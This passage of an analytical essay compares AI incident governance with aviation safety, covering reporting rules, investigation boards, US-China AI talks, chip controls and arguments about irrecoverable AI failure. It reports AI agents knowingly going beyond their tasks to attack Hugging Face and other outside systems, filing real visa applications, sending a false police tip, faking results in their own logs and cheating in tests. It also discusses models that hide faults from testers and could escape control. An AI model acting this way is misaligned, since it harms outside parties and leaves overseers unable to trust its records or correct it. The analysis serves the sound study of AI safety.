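| Air accidents under Annex 13 | Yes | Yes, serious ones | Yes, with a public report |
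| California's SB 53 | Yes | Generally no | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most capable models | No | Not required |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No | Yes | No, the company looks for the root cause |

The White House's Super Intelligence Force has also said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process. This requirement sounds stricter than the practices, but the force is so far an advisory body.

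Senator Ed Markey's bill would create something closer to an accident investigation board. According to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, the president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them. The board could subpoena witnesses and would review attacks by AI agents on federal systems or critical infrastructure. An attack on Hugging Face might not qualify, and a case with no outside victim probably would not.

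The United States has tried a similar body for ordinary hacking. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, severely criticised Microsoft's security culture in 2024 after a break-in through the company's systems. The board had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies. The new administration dismissed its members in January 2025, before they had finished an inquiry into Chinese attacks on telephone companies. A board that Congress creates by law would be harder to abolish, which is a good reason to prefer legislation such as Markey's to another executive order.

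### Candour and lawsuits

An honest incident report can be as useful to someone suing the company as to an engineer. Hoefer notes that such a report may record when the company discovered a fault, what its engineers knew and which safeguards failed. California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's employees had reason to be careful about what they wrote down.

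Copying aviation's rule would help, but a broad version could do harm. An injured person often has no evidence about an AI system except the developer's logs. If a safe harbour kept those logs out of court, a company could protect itself from lawsuits by reporting everything promptly. A rule that kept only the investigators' conclusions out of court, and still allowed the logs, would preserve more of the victim's case.

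Another way to encourage candour is to let individual employees report, as NASA's scheme does. Under the American practices, companies mostly decide what to share. With a scheme like NASA's, an engineer who saw strange messages in May could have sent a short account to a body with no power to punish anyone, and its analysts might have noticed similar accounts from other developers. NIST is a plausible home for such a scheme because it doesn't regulate AI companies. But with only a few frontier developers, NIST would find it much harder to disguise a report's source than NASA does with 100,000 reports a year.

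### Incidents that nobody notices

An AI agent's failure can be harder to notice than an airliner crash, because the agent can do something wrong in a few minutes and leave only a few lines in a log that nobody reads.

Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 show how long this can last. Hoefer describes a model that was supposed to practise on a copy of an American government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

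In the second case, a model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that detecting and reporting it had taken roughly two months. Nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic discovered the tip, so better monitoring would have helped much more than a rule requiring a report within 15 days of discovery.

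Another case took even longer to find. SecurityWeek reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system during a test in January, and that Anthropic only found the records in August. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When a fault takes seven months to find, newer models may already have it.

Publicity did help prompt other companies to look for incidents of their own. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and nine days later Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins that the company had found by reviewing old transcripts. Anthropic urged other developers to do the same. Its search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the batch containing the January case, which Anthropic found while gathering material for an investigation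 by METR. So an outside inquiry can uncover incidents just by making a company collect its records.

### Can investigators replay an AI failure?

AI investigators could have much more evidence than air investigators usually do, because a developer can record every command an agent gives, every reply it receives and the text of its reasoning. After the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines jet, nobody stopped the cockpit recorder in time. It kept only two hours of sound, so it recorded over the event.

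A developer can also put a model through the same situation many times with no memory of earlier runs, which air crash investigators can't do with a flight crew. If investigators suspect that agents misbehave because they have no way to give up on a task, they could run 1,000 copies with the original instructions and 1,000 with permission to report that the task is impossible. If 50 copies in the first group attack an outside system and only five in the second do, being unable to give up almost certainly contributed.

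The Hugging Face case shows how far practice can fall short of this. METR found that many transcripts lacked small pieces, and that the agents had tried hard to falsify the rest. Agents had inserted fake results into at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to detect. Unlike an aircraft with a flight recorder, an AI agent may try to alter the record of its own actions, so AI developers need to keep logs where agents can't reach them.

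The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, with many running to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One failed to make clear that an agent's actions were plainly malicious and deceptive. METR found no deliberate lies but could not rule them out. A different developer's model might have been safer, though its work would still have needed checking.

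METR also could not rerun the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible security measure, but it prevented the most useful experiments.

Even with access, a replay might not reproduce the event. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. If an agent does something once in 10,000 runs, investigators need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. In this case they would also have to recreate hundreds of agents reacting to one another's messages, and one different reply early on could change everything that followed.

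A successful replay shows which conditions make the behaviour more likely, which may be enough to prevent a repeat, but it doesn't show how the model came to respond to them that way. The agents' written reasoning offers some clues, since several agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on. But the text may leave out what caused the decision, and the reason an agent gave would not explain why training produced an agent that found it convincing.

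To answer that, investigators would have to examine the training itself. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should cover whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's repairs would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that investigators could publish the basic facts sooner if they conducted a narrower inquiry.

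Both kinds of inquiry need evidence that the developer might otherwise delete or lock away. A rule could require the developer to keep the model, its training records and its logs after a serious incident, and to let investigators run the model on isolated computers. Aviation regulators have similarly long required airlines to carry flight recorders, because investigators can't record a flight after it has crashed.

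## Is rivalry over AI more global than rivalry over aircraft and cars?

Aviation, like AI, is full of national rivalry. Governments have paid for airliners and lobbied for them since the first jets. AI is unusual in lacking most of the arrangements that have kept the rivalry over aircraft compatible with safety, such as the treaty that lets several countries take part in an air-accident inquiry.

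### The rivalry that aviation did have

Britain's Comet began carrying passengers in May 1952, more than six years before its American rival, the Boeing 707. The two break-ups of 1954 took the Comet out of service. An improved version began flying the Atlantic in October 1958, but the larger 707 followed three weeks later and won most of the market. British investigators had published the cause of the break-ups, so Boeing could learn from its competitor's disaster.

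The contest over supersonic airliners was more openly political. Britain and France built Concorde together, while the Soviet Union hurried to get ahead with the Tupolev Tu-144, which first flew on the last day of 1968, two months before Concorde. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris air show in 1973, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. The Soviet airline Aeroflot began carrying passengers on the Tu-144 in November 1977 and stopped after 55 flights, days after another one crashed on a test flight. It carried them only between Moscow and Alma-Ata, inside the Soviet Union, so no foreign regulator had to approve the aircraft. Concorde's owners needed American permission to fly to New York, which they did not fully obtain until 1977.

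Boeing and Airbus have since divided most of the market for large jetliners between them. In December 2010, Airbus offered a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. In July 2011, American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. Boeing then dropped the idea of an all-new aircraft and put new engines on the 737 to make the 737 MAX. Competition between only two firms was therefore enough to create the pressure behind the MAX, one of the best-known cases in the argument from engineering disasters.

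Carmakers are rivals across borders too, and Ford designed the Pinto in a hurry to compete with imported cars. But a carmaker has to meet the rules of each country where it sells, so cars built in Japan for the American market must still meet American crash standards.

### Why a rival's regulator is a useful check

Fifty-two countries signed the Chicago Convention in December 1944. The convention set up what became the International Civil Aviation Organization, which writes minimum standards for aircraft, crews and airports. A country must accept another's airworthiness certificate if the rules behind it meet those standards. Each country also keeps full control of its own airspace.

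Before an airline can register a new type of foreign aircraft at home, its country's regulator normally reviews the original approval. Europe's EASA does this for Boeing's aircraft, and the FAA does it for Airbus's. The second regulator relies heavily on the first one's work, so it can miss the same fault, as EASA did when it accepted the 737 MAX in 2017.

The foreign check worked better after the second MAX crash, on 10 March 2019:

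| Date | What regulators did |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds the MAX, and Indonesia follows. The FAA says the aircraft is airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, the EU and India stop MAX flights |
| 13 March | Canada closes its airspace to the MAX, and the United States grounds it a few hours later |

On 12 March the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding the MAX. It later grounded the plane, citing new satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site, but by then American airlines were among the few still flying it. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France for analysis, although the aircraft was American-made.

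Neither the Chinese nor the European regulator was a neutral judge of Boeing, because China was in a trade war with the United States and Airbus is European. That was partly why they were useful, since a rival's regulator has less reason to protect the manufacturer. Grounding the MAX also hurt Chinese airlines, which flew about a quarter of those in service. The FAA could not return the plane to service worldwide on its own. It cleared the MAX in November 2020, but EASA did not do so until January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

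### Airlines that agreed not to compete on safety

Airlines have a reason to care about one another's accidents if passengers respond to a crash by avoiding all airlines. The evidence that passengers do this is mixed. Many people stopped flying after the attacks of September 2001, but those were not accidents. The economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied American crashes in the 1980s and found that the crashes generally had little effect on demand. Airline managers may still act out of fear that a crash will reduce confidence in all airlines.

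In 1997, American airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. According to Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, its members decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety and would share their data openly. Analysts combine confidential reports from staff with recordings from ordinary flights. They can spot trends, such as aircraft approaching a certain runway too fast, before anyone crashes.

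The team reported that the risk of death on American airlines fell by 83% in about a decade. Its work was only part of the reason, because airlines were also buying safer aircraft and fitting better warning equipment. But a warning that reaches every airline is clearly better than one that stays inside a single airline, as United's did before the TWA crash of 1974.

Higgins, a professor of aviation at the University of North Dakota, thinks AI companies resemble the early aviation industry because each firm works on safety alone, mostly after something has gone wrong. He proposes a group for AI similar to aviation's, and a button on every AI product for reporting harmful answers to both the group and the developer. He slightly understates what exists, since several leading developers already share some information about threats and vulnerabilities through an association, the Frontier Model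 Forum. However, the Forum has no regulator among its members and nothing like the routine data that aviation collects from every flight.

The airlines also agreed to much less than people now ask of AI developers. They shared information about hazards, but none promised to delay a new aircraft or fly fewer routes. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and each loses money if the others cheat.

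### Hunt's test of the race to the bottom

A race to the bottom happens when each competitor lowers its safety standards because the others have lowered theirs, or might. In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, Hunt (2020) looked for one in aviation companies' use of AI. Earlier research on AI races had been almost entirely theoretical, so Hunt interviewed a wide range of experts about how economic and political competition was affecting the industry.

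Hunt found limited evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Regulation had made companies cautious about putting AI into anything that could bring down an aircraft. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, describes their approach as measured, starting with non-critical uses. The slow progress since then towards a standard for neural networks suggests Hunt was right about the caution.

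Interviews are a weak way to detect corner-cutting, because people inside an industry may not notice it or admit to it. Hunt's study also appeared while the MAX was still grounded, after competition had damaged safety elsewhere in the same industry. Still, his finding is evidence against the idea that competition always makes safety worse. It is much weaker evidence about frontier AI, because the aviation companies he studied needed a regulator's consent to put a neural network in charge of a flight, however much they wanted to beat a rival.

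### Do the same restraints work on AI?

The United States issues no certificate for a frontier model, so a foreign regulator has no American approval to review or reject. The closest equivalent is the European Commission's power to restrict a model in the EU, which is a real threat to a company that wants European customers. The Commission can act against an American product that the American government has left alone, much as China could in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did.

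Losing a market hurts an AI developer less than it hurts Boeing in one respect, because a developer can use an unreleased model to write its own software or help build the next model, while an airliner earns nothing until somebody flies it. American and Chinese regulators can also put little pressure on each other's developers by restricting market access, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China.

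Customers are also a weaker restraint on AI developers. A passenger who reads about a crash can easily imagine having been on board, but an ordinary ChatGPT user had no similar reason to feel in danger when OpenAI's agents harmed the company Hugging Face in July 2026. A more frightening incident might turn people against every developer at once, but that would happen after the harm.

Military competition makes agreement harder still. The Chicago Convention leaves out military aircraft, so governments could accept common rules for airliners without limiting their air forces. They cannot separate civilian from military uses of frontier AI as easily, since the same model may help with office work and with planning an attack. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that American laboratories must keep their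 lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. A government that believes this has a reason to treat a safety delay as a military loss.

In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He expects fatal mistakes to recur until a catastrophe forces a rethink. Aviation safety has often improved after fatal crashes too, but those crashes did not risk starting a war.

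Frontier AI models are also easier to copy than airliners. China's state planemaker, COMAC, was founded in 2008 to build large airliners, but its C919 did not carry paying passengers until 2023. Even then, it lacked European and American approval, which kept it out of those markets. A company trying to match a frontier AI model can train its own model on that model's answers or start from an open-weight model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models.

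This gap limits what a slowdown by the leaders alone could achieve. If the leaders stopped improving their models and open-weight developers kept up their pace, the open-weight developers would catch up in about four months. If the leaders continued at half speed, catching up would take about eight months. It might take longer, because developers that learn from the leaders' models would also slow down once the leaders did. But an agreement meant to last for years would have to include the open-weight developers.

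### Calls to slow down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. The other two depend on rivals, which fits Amodei's earlier refusal to have Anthropic stop alone. Employees of AI companies have also called for slower development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

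President Trump has refused to slow the industry down. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred name for AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said its bad elements need watching. When he agreed to an alert system with China in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

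Prominent Chinese experts have rejected a general slowdown too. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports on a forum in Hong Kong, held after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both published new calls for caution on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered most. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suspected that the American executives had interests of their own. He suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports.

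Gong's proposal is more demanding than he suggests. Aviation also requires approval before use, which often delays new aircraft, so a government that adopted the whole system for AI would slow at least some releases.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China and the United States agreed in principle to talk about AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) records. They held the first dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

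Trump and Xi did not settle on a name for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares with the American one, uses "AI". The two texts are otherwise almost the same in content, and neither commits developers to anything.

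On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, thinks the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from comparing tests towards requiring them, which is closer to what the Chicago Convention did for aircraft.

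EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Governments also can't use the channel to warn each other about an incident that nobody has recognised. In July 2026, OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

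Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a broader Chinese version, in which Xi called on both countries to always keep AI under human control. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump told reporters safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions.

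The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). At the start of December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two countries' armed forces were also talking more often, including about how to avoid dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Those talks are an encouraging precedent because they show that the two countries can discuss accidents while they remain rivals. However, a planned memorandum on preventing accidents was making slow progress, which suggests that agreement on AI could also take time.

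### Few firms and few chipmakers

Many countries compete over AI, but a handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable models, which may make agreement easier. By comparison, almost 200 countries belong to the International Civil Aviation Organization. If each party to an agreement has a 5% chance of breaking it in a given year, independently of the others, an agreement among five parties has a 77% chance of surviving the year, and one among 30 parties has a 21% chance.

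The Soviet Union stayed out of the Chicago aviation system in 1944 and joined only in 1970. Western countries could manage without it because few Soviet airliners competed for their passengers. They would find it harder to run a similar system for AI without China, because Americans can download a Chinese open-weight model in minutes.

The supply of chips gives governments a way to enforce an agreement. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A few governments could in principle control who gets the chips and require the data centres that use them to accept inspection.

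Checking compliance would still be much harder than checking a grounding. Anyone with flight-tracking data could see whether a 737 MAX was in the air. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling models while they are in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that wants to evade it.

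Counting the chips used in training would also miss some of the danger, because developers can get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. In Ansari's illustration, a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power reaches the same ability this way, so an inspector who looked only for the largest training runs would overlook it.

The US government currently uses the chip supply to stay ahead of China, which makes the supply harder to use for a joint agreement. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule took effect on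 the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures.

The restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they also encourage China to make its own chips. TechRadar reports that Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips that they can legally buy. Bessent attributes this to their efforts to build their own supply, and thinks they are many years behind. If he is right, there is still time to negotiate an agreement that relies on controlling chips. Once China can make enough advanced chips, foreign governments can no longer enforce such an agreement by cutting off China's supply.

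## Do the differences make the comparison understate AI risk?

Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 when it developed the MAX, and it needed approval from a regulator with thousands of staff. If commercial pressure could stop people from learning about a fault in those conditions, it should do so more easily at an AI company, where nobody fully understands the product and no regulator has to approve it. This is the main reason to think the history of engineering disasters understates the danger from AI.

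Barkett and colleagues support the argument with four mechanisms. Two of them, production pressure and false assurance from earlier successes, weakened NASA's standards before *Challenger*. The other two are structural secrecy, in which the division of labour keeps engineers' knowledge from reaching decision-makers, and eroded oversight, in which regulators come to trust the companies they regulate. According to the paper, the historical cases showed these mechanisms one at a time, while AI developers face all four together. That exaggerates the contrast, because the MAX case alone combined at least three: pressure over pilot training, a simulator result that apparently never reached the FAA, and a regulator that had delegated much of the checking. Eroded oversight also takes time to develop. The FAA trusted Boeing after decades of mostly successful cooperation, and no AI regulator has dealt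 with OpenAI for that long.

The lack of understanding is a better reason for concern. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing AI risk, treats any poorly understood part of a system as a source of risk in itself. It quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said after the *Challenger* disaster that when equipment behaves unexpectedly, it may deviate even further next time. If a seal erodes a third of the way through for unknown reasons, it could erode completely on the next flight. OpenAI's staff had a similar warning in May 2026, when they saw agents exchanging messages without permission but did not understand the significance of what they saw.

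### Why weak institutions are not enough for the conclusion

The "even more so" argument works only if no other difference between aircraft and AI lowers the risk enough to offset the differences that raise it. For example, even if a strong swimmer drowned crossing a river, a weak swimmer may be safer crossing where the water is only waist-deep.

Suppose an aircraft maker misses 10 dangerous faults and takes 100 days to repair each one. The public is exposed to faults for 1,000 days, counting each fault separately. An AI developer with weaker testing misses 50 faults but repairs each in 10 days, which exposes the public for 500 days, half as long despite five times as many missed faults. But if an AI fault does three times as much damage per day, the AI developer causes more harm.

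Weak institutions therefore make AI more dangerous than aircraft only if they outweigh AI's advantages, such as easier repair. Three other differences would make AI more dangerous even if its institutions were as good as aviation's.

### Copies of a model share its faults

Copies of an AI model share the same flaws and can all meet the same trigger on the same day, such as a banking crisis or a misleading web page that thousands of agents read. Every 737 MAX in service in March 2019 also had the same flawed software, but it became dangerous only when a sensor on a particular aircraft gave false readings, and the two crashes were more than four months apart.

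Suppose 1,000 companies use AI agents to manage their payments, and each agent has a 1% chance of mishandling a banking crisis. If the agents fail independently, about 10 companies will be in trouble, and more than 30 is extremely unlikely. If the agents all run on the same model, and it handles the crisis either well everywhere or badly everywhere, the average is still 10 companies, but there is a 99% chance that no agent fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The economy could absorb 10 such failures more easily than 1,000 at once.

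In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) considers a more extreme version, in which AI systems that seek power against people's wishes could overwhelm humanity without coordinating. A war or natural disaster, for example, might give many of them the same opportunity. If two systems go wrong six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second starts, but they may not manage this if the gap is a few days.

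Copies of a model don't always act alike. Nearly all of OpenAI's 1,200 agents were copies of one research model, but about 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had different tasks, and a model's output is partly random. A shared fault can also help engineers, because what they learn from one copy applies to the rest.

That advantage shrinks if the developer uses the same model to look for the faults. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a hypothetical developer that makes 10,000 copies of an AI that can do world-class research. If the AI has a blind spot about badly designed safety tests, all the copies might approve a test that at least one of 10,000 human researchers would probably question.

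### A capable model may hide a fault from its testers

A model that can tell when it is being tested might misbehave only when it has access to something valuable, so its failures would mostly happen where they do the most damage.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) compares testing such a model to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. A dishonest person who understands the situation will repay the ten dollars. In a comment on his essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project argues that rocket engineers, by contrast, can replace an astronaut with a dummy of the same mass, because the rocket can't work out that the flight is a test and behave differently.

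Hiding a fault isn't easy, though. Paul Christiano (2022) argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that developers constantly train models to do impressive things, so training tends to weed out any model that hides its abilities. This is a good reason to doubt that a very capable model could pass for a weak one. It is less reassuring about intentions, since a model could show all its abilities and still conceal what it would do if nobody could stop it. Christiano also thinks researchers can study deceptive behaviour before it becomes dangerous. The researcher Sam Marks similarly expects that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often and detectably in METR's tests, which gives this view some support.

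### The harm has no ceiling like a full aircraft

The deadliest accident in aviation history killed 583 people in 1977, when two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife. A crash can also kill people on the ground, but the number of seats roughly limits the death toll of an ordinary accident. An AI model that drafts emails can probably do only limited harm too, but one with access to power grids, laboratories or weapons could do far more harm than any single aircraft.

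The highest estimates of AI risk concern superintelligence, AI that is better than people at almost every mental task. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth if it escaped human control. In his review of the book, Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, contrasts this with a spacecraft crashing on Mars, after which its owners can build another in a few years for hundreds of millions of dollars.

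Many people doubt that AI could cause human extinction. Adler quotes one of them, the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who is skeptical partly because he thinks intelligence is a smaller advantage than Yudkowsky and Soares assume in their book. Lee still fully expects an AI system to escape from a developer at some point and cause significant damage across the internet. Adler is not certain of the book's conclusion either, but he considers even a 1% or 2% chance of everyone dying far too high to tolerate.

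When the harm an incident can cause has no low ceiling, past incidents are a poor guide to the average harm. Suppose an AI incident normally costs $1 million, but one in 100,000 costs $10 trillion. The rare disaster adds $100 million to the expected cost of every incident. Yet after 1,000 incidents, there is a 99% chance that none of them was such a disaster, and an insurer who relied on them would then set the price about a hundred times too low.

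### Yudkowsky's argument about a single critical attempt

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that people must align a dangerously powerful AI on the "first critical try". Aligning an AI means giving it goals that match what people want, and a try is critical if failure would leave nobody able to try again. He thought ordinary scientists could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

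His 2026 essay uses two NASA missions to show why a plan for correcting mistakes doesn't make a project safe. The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had planned for problems like this by making it possible to update the lander's software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at Earth. The lander could no longer receive instructions, so the engineers couldn't send a correction.

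An AI developer's ability to repair a model depends on equipment and information that the fault may also damage. For example, a plan to switch off any agent whose logs show misbehavior depends on accurate logs, but OpenAI's agents inserted fake results into some of their own logs during the Hugging Face attack.

In 1993, NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer after 11 months of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve and gathered in the pipes, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the relevant chemistry and physics very well, had experience from earlier probes, and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but none of its tests reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

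Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is a harder case of the same problem because researchers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. Every safe experiment therefore differs from the critical attempt in at least one important way. He also thinks they understand a model's thinking far less well than NASA understood valves.

These two missions don't show how often single attempts fail, because Yudkowsky chose them for having failed. Viking 1, by contrast, landed safely in 1976 on NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and worked for years longer than the 90 days planned. Yudkowsky's response to such successes is that good engineers succeed partly by refusing projects they don't understand well enough. An aerospace engineer who could land a probe on Mars, for example, would not agree to release a contagious virus designed to stop ageing. Viking's success is therefore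 encouraging for AI only if building a safe superintelligence is more like landing a probe than like designing that virus.

### Can developers learn enough beforehand?

Christiano accepts that there will be a critical attempt, but objects that Yudkowsky often writes as if developers could learn nothing about alignment before it. Christiano expects them to learn a lot from trial and error and from small models that reproduce particular failures. He also doubts that they will face one enormous jump from weak AI to strong AI, since they can keep training and testing as AI's abilities gradually grow.

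Carlsmith adds that developers can learn from any failure that people survive. For example, they might catch an AI trying to take over, stop it and study what happened. He cites the moon landing as a complicated project that succeeded the first time because engineers had practised under similar but less dangerous conditions. He also argues that having only one attempt doesn't by itself make failure likely. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical attempt, because the water could be poisoned and the drinker might not survive to learn from it. People drink it anyway because poison is so unlikely.

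Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied developers could learn something. One commenter on his essay gives the analogy of an artist who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Telling her that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer her question. NASA learned a lot from its earlier probes, but not enough to save the Mars Observer.

Marks, who had earlier criticized Yudkowsky, agrees that there will be critical attempts. He expects work on weaker AI to make a large difference to the chance of catastrophe, depending on how much time developers have, whether they use it well, and how closely the weaker AI resembles what comes next. He also says that the essay doesn't settle how useful this work will be. That seems right, because careful people learned too little to save the Mars Observer but enough to land on the moon, and neither case shows which outcome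 is more likely for superintelligence.

Competition may affect the answer more than the science does. Christiano thinks that having only one critical attempt makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific problem much less. A company can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so it may never be forced to solve it. Boeing could not sell an airliner that regularly crashed, but an AI developer could earn billions from a model that does its work well and would be dangerous only if it had more power. A rival that skipped the research on that danger could release its model sooner.

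### A simple model of irrecoverable failure

The commenter from the AI Futures Project expects several critical attempts, because each generation of AI may help build the next. With only two attempts, each with an independent one-in-three chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 56%.

A simple model extends this calculation to every serious failure that happens before AI matures. Suppose there are *N* such failures, and each has a chance *q* of being irrecoverable, as a failed critical attempt would be. The chance of surviving any one failure is 1 − *q*, so the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *q*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one irrecoverable failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

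| Chance that a failure is irrecoverable (*q*) | 20 failures | 200 failures | 2,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured either number for AI. In the table, reducing the number of failures from 200 to 20 lowers the chance of at least one irrecoverable failure about as much as making each failure a tenth as likely to be irrecoverable, except where that outcome is already almost certain.

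Weak institutions raise *N*. Suppose ten developers face the same 20 faults. If they learn from each other's failures, the industry has 20 failures. If each developer has to discover every fault for itself, the industry has 200. With *q* at 1%, failing to share the lessons would raise the chance of an irrecoverable failure from 18% to 87%.

Greater capability may raise *q*, because a more powerful model can do more damage before anyone stops it. In aviation, *q* has been practically zero, since no crash could stop the rest of the world from learning from it. The industry could therefore have thousands of crashes and still become very safe. If *q* is also zero for AI, weak institutions will cause more ordinary accidents but never an irrecoverable one. If *q* is even 0.1%, the aviation record is falsely reassuring, because an AI industry that had to learn from thousands of failures would probably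 have an irrecoverable one among them.

The model assumes that failures are independent and that *q* stays the same, and both assumptions are doubtful. Copies of one AI model can fail together, and failures that people could handle one at a time might be irrecoverable if they happen at once.

Nobody knows the right value of *q* either, and using an average can overstate the danger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI failures are never irrecoverable and a 50% chance that *q* is 2%. Using the average of 1% gives an 87% chance of at least one irrecoverable failure among 200. The correct figure is 49%, because there is a 50% chance that none of the failures can be irrecoverable.

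If *q* rises over time, the early record will be misleading. Suppose the first 100 failures each have a 0.01% chance of being irrecoverable, and the next 100, involving more capable models, each have a 1% chance. The chance of at least one irrecoverable failure is 64% across all 200, but only about 1% across the first 100. Developers would very probably recover from all of the first 100 and might conclude that AI failures were always recoverable, which is the false assurance that Barkett and colleagues describe.

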